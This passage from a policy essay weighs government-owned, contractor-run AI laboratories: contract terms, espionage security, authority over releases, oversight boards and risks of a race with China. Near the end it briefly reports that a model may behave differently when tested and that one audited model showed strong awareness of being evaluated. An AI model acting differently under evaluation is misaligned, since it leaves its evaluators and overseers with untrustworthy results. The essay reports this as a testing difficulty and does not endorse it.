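| Government decides who owns inventions | Competitors may get the company's best methods | No |
| Government uses the parent company's patents free | Nearest equivalent is free use of the company's weights and training code | No |
| No profit on sales to the laboratory, except communications equipment | A similar exception for AI would cover the company's main product | No |
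| Government sets secrecy rules and can demand records | Records may also describe the commercial model | Only if the two projects are separate |
| Government bears all liability, even for negligence | Covers accidents on the site better than misuse elsewhere | Partly |

The government could fix some of these terms. It could make researchers wait a year before returning to commercial work, or it could share new methods with every vetted American company, as the AEC did with access permits. It could also pay the company for the weights and for lost sales. Each fix would make the contract less like AT&T's, and at some point buying a finished model would be simpler.

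### The case for a government laboratory

Security is the best reason to try anyway. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a startup cannot protect superintelligence from an all-out espionage campaign without the government's help. Harris and Harris believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. A researcher told them that people at one company joked it was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because so many people were probably spying on it. Their evidence comes largely from anonymous interviews, so outsiders cannot check how bad the problem is. But few experts think the companies could stop a determined state.

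Harris and Harris also quote a former OpenAI researcher, who guessed that the company expected at most mild punishment for bad security, while better security might make it lose the race. Cost reimbursement would remove that conflict, because a contractor would lose nothing by being careful if the government paid for the guards, the isolated computers and the delays.

The RAND study sets out five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand spy agencies with a thousand or more specialists. AI Frontiers describes possible measures for that level, including data centres with no outside connection, armed guards and checks on every component for hidden flaws. A company could build such a data centre on its own land with government help, so this security doesn't strictly require government ownership. Government ownership doesn't guarantee security either. The NSA had strict security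 when its contractor Edward Snowden leaked its files, and afterwards it began requiring two people to approve sensitive actions.

Public authority over release is another attraction. Gibbons worries that the heads of a few companies can decide to release models that might eventually harm millions of people. The Cairo Review says the Fable 5 dispute in June left it unclear who had the authority to delay or restrict a model. If the government owned the weights, it would clearly have that authority. However, licensing could give officials the same power at far lower cost, and an unchecked President is not obviously safer than an unchecked chief executive. Gibbons compares the companies' power with the President's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, which many Americans also dislike.

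Supporters of the contractor model also hope to combine this authority with private skill and pay. Poneman's point that the government lacked the capacity to build the bomb alone applies to AI too, and a contractor can pay more than the civil service. But it cannot easily offer researchers a share in the growth of a government-owned laboratory, and many researchers would dislike the working conditions. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Nevo replied that only the small groups working directly with the weights would need such strict isolation. That makes recruitment easier, but by one measure nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, and many of them might fail or refuse the background checks.

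### Openness, power and the race

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue that a secret, military project would make the public distrust AI. They blame nuclear power's troubles partly on its association with weapons. They prefer the model of the Apollo programme, which had civilian leadership and was much more open. Martell knows the military from the inside, having been the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer.

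Private AI research is hardly open now. Anthropic's cuts to METR's report show how much a company may keep secret for commercial reasons, and Oak Ridge published a great deal under government ownership. But commercial secrets usually spread within a few years as people change jobs, whereas an AI equivalent of Restricted Data would still bind them at every later employer. It might also cover methods that university researchers had discovered independently.

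Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that competition reveals which ideas work, and that officials would end up choosing which firms and methods deserved support. He was responding mainly to plans for public shareholdings, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of each large AI company. A contractor-run laboratory need not go that far, since other companies could keep competing with it. Thierer's economic objection becomes much stronger if the project also takes most of the chips.

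The fear of concentrated power is harder to answer. Chessen and Martell point out that democracy depends on spreading power, and a secret project would put much of it in few hands. Even Harris and Harris, who want a superintelligence project, warn that traditional checks and balances were not designed for one. They propose something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or small group could use superintelligence alone.

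Hastings-Woodhouse describes in more detail how to supervise such a project. She wants Congress to create a board of technical experts that could forbid training a new model. The project would have internal auditors, a separate team to estimate the risk of catastrophe, and a way for staff to object anonymously through a representative. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. For urgent warnings, she suggests copying a government system for intelligence alerts. In its first year, that system cut the time an alert took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one.

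These are good ideas, and the anonymous channel might have helped at Los Alamos, where the cleanup contractor's staff were reluctant to report problems. But the Energy Department has had contractor assurance systems, inspectors and auditors for years, and it still misses serious failures. A board could stop a project only if it learned the truth in time and its members were willing to defy a President who thought China was about to win.

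That pressure could come partly from the project itself. Barnett and Scher expect a national project to alarm other countries, and China might respond by racing harder or threatening sabotage. In their judgement, such a project carries a high risk of loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule, but a low risk of misuse by terrorists and other rogue groups. They judge that lightly regulated private development carries a high risk of both loss of control and misuse, and a moderate risk of war and authoritarian rule. They favour neither option and would prefer an international ability to halt dangerous AI development.

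Chessen and Martell doubt that the United States would win a race to build, because China is so good at large infrastructure. They cite its plans for 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035. Kaplan's account weakens this argument, since better methods can make up for fewer power stations. It also weakens the argument for an enormous government data centre.

The Cairo Review argues that the more American companies stress both the dangers of AI and the need to stay ahead of China, the more Beijing will see them as part of a national security project. The NSA's reported use of Mythos can only have encouraged that view. A government laboratory would therefore confirm an existing suspicion and make it harder to dispel. Chinese officials can learn something about private companies from their products and publications, but they would have to guess what a secret laboratory was doing, and military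 planners tend to assume the worst.

A single project has one possible advantage in a crisis. Barnett and Scher note that halting American development might be easier if the government had fewer developers to coordinate. That only helps if the project's leaders want to halt, and they may not want to after spending hundreds of billions of dollars to win a race.

### Smaller jobs for a contractor

A government-owned laboratory could test models for dangerous capabilities, adapt commercial models for classified work, or give companies a secure place to train their own models, without having to build the country's best model itself. In each case, most open research could stay in the companies, though the separation needed between open and classified work would differ.

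| Use | Staff | Weights | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure training site | Small cleared teams from each company, kept apart, with a neutral contractor running the site | Stay on the site, with two people approving any transfer | Companies publish research done elsewhere, and reviewers check papers based on work at the site |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Testers who work for no AI company, with a delay before they may join one | Company lends a copy on isolated computers and the laboratory deletes it after testing | General methods and overall results, without instructions for causing harm |
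| Classified versions of commercial models | Cleared staff adapt the model, and do not work on the commercial version at the same time | Commercial weights go in, but adapted weights never come out | Nothing about secret data or uses, while the company publishes its general research as before |

A secure training site would make the most of what the government does well. It knows how to guard buildings and investigate staff, and Idaho National Laboratory already keeps competing reactor companies' secrets apart. The Genesis Mission would not provide such a site as it stands. According to an article in the Hamiltonian Journal, the mission has no mechanism for bringing in the private sector's large-scale AI development. But a company wants to sell what it trains. If the weights can never leave the site, the model can serve only as many customers as the site's computers can handle. Moving them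 to an ordinary data centre would remove that limit but end the site's protection. The site would be most useful for models that a company was not ready to release, which may also be the most dangerous ones.

Classified versions fit how the government already uses AI, since Anthropic had put Claude into classified systems before its dispute with the Pentagon. The company would train a general model, and cleared staff would then adapt a copy with secret data. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Response to Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* recommends similar protections for the Energy Department's sensitive data, including isolated computing and export controls on models trained with it. Because the secrets would be mainly in the data, the company's researchers could continue to publish their general methods. However, staff at the site would often have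 to adapt new releases to keep the classified version from falling behind. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 only two months later. The contract would also have to settle which uses the company could refuse.

Testing AI models fits the old arrangement best. The government would be the main buyer, and the product would be a report. It could hire a contractor that sold no AI models, so there would be no commercial version to confuse with the secret one. The contractor would also need far fewer computers than a company training new models. Lockwood, who doubts that the government can lead in AI generally, still lists trustworthiness, safety and security among the subjects in which the government has a special interest. AT&T's terms would need few changes, although the government would probably have to pay a modest fee to attract a good operator.

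Even this job has difficulties. Testers need the newest model before its release, so the government would need a law or a firm agreement to get it. The model may also behave differently during a test. 机器之心 reports that in Anthropic's own audit of four recent models, Fable 5.2 scored best on alignment but also showed the most awareness of being evaluated. And the testing laboratory would hold copies of several companies' most capable models, so it would need better security than any of those companies.
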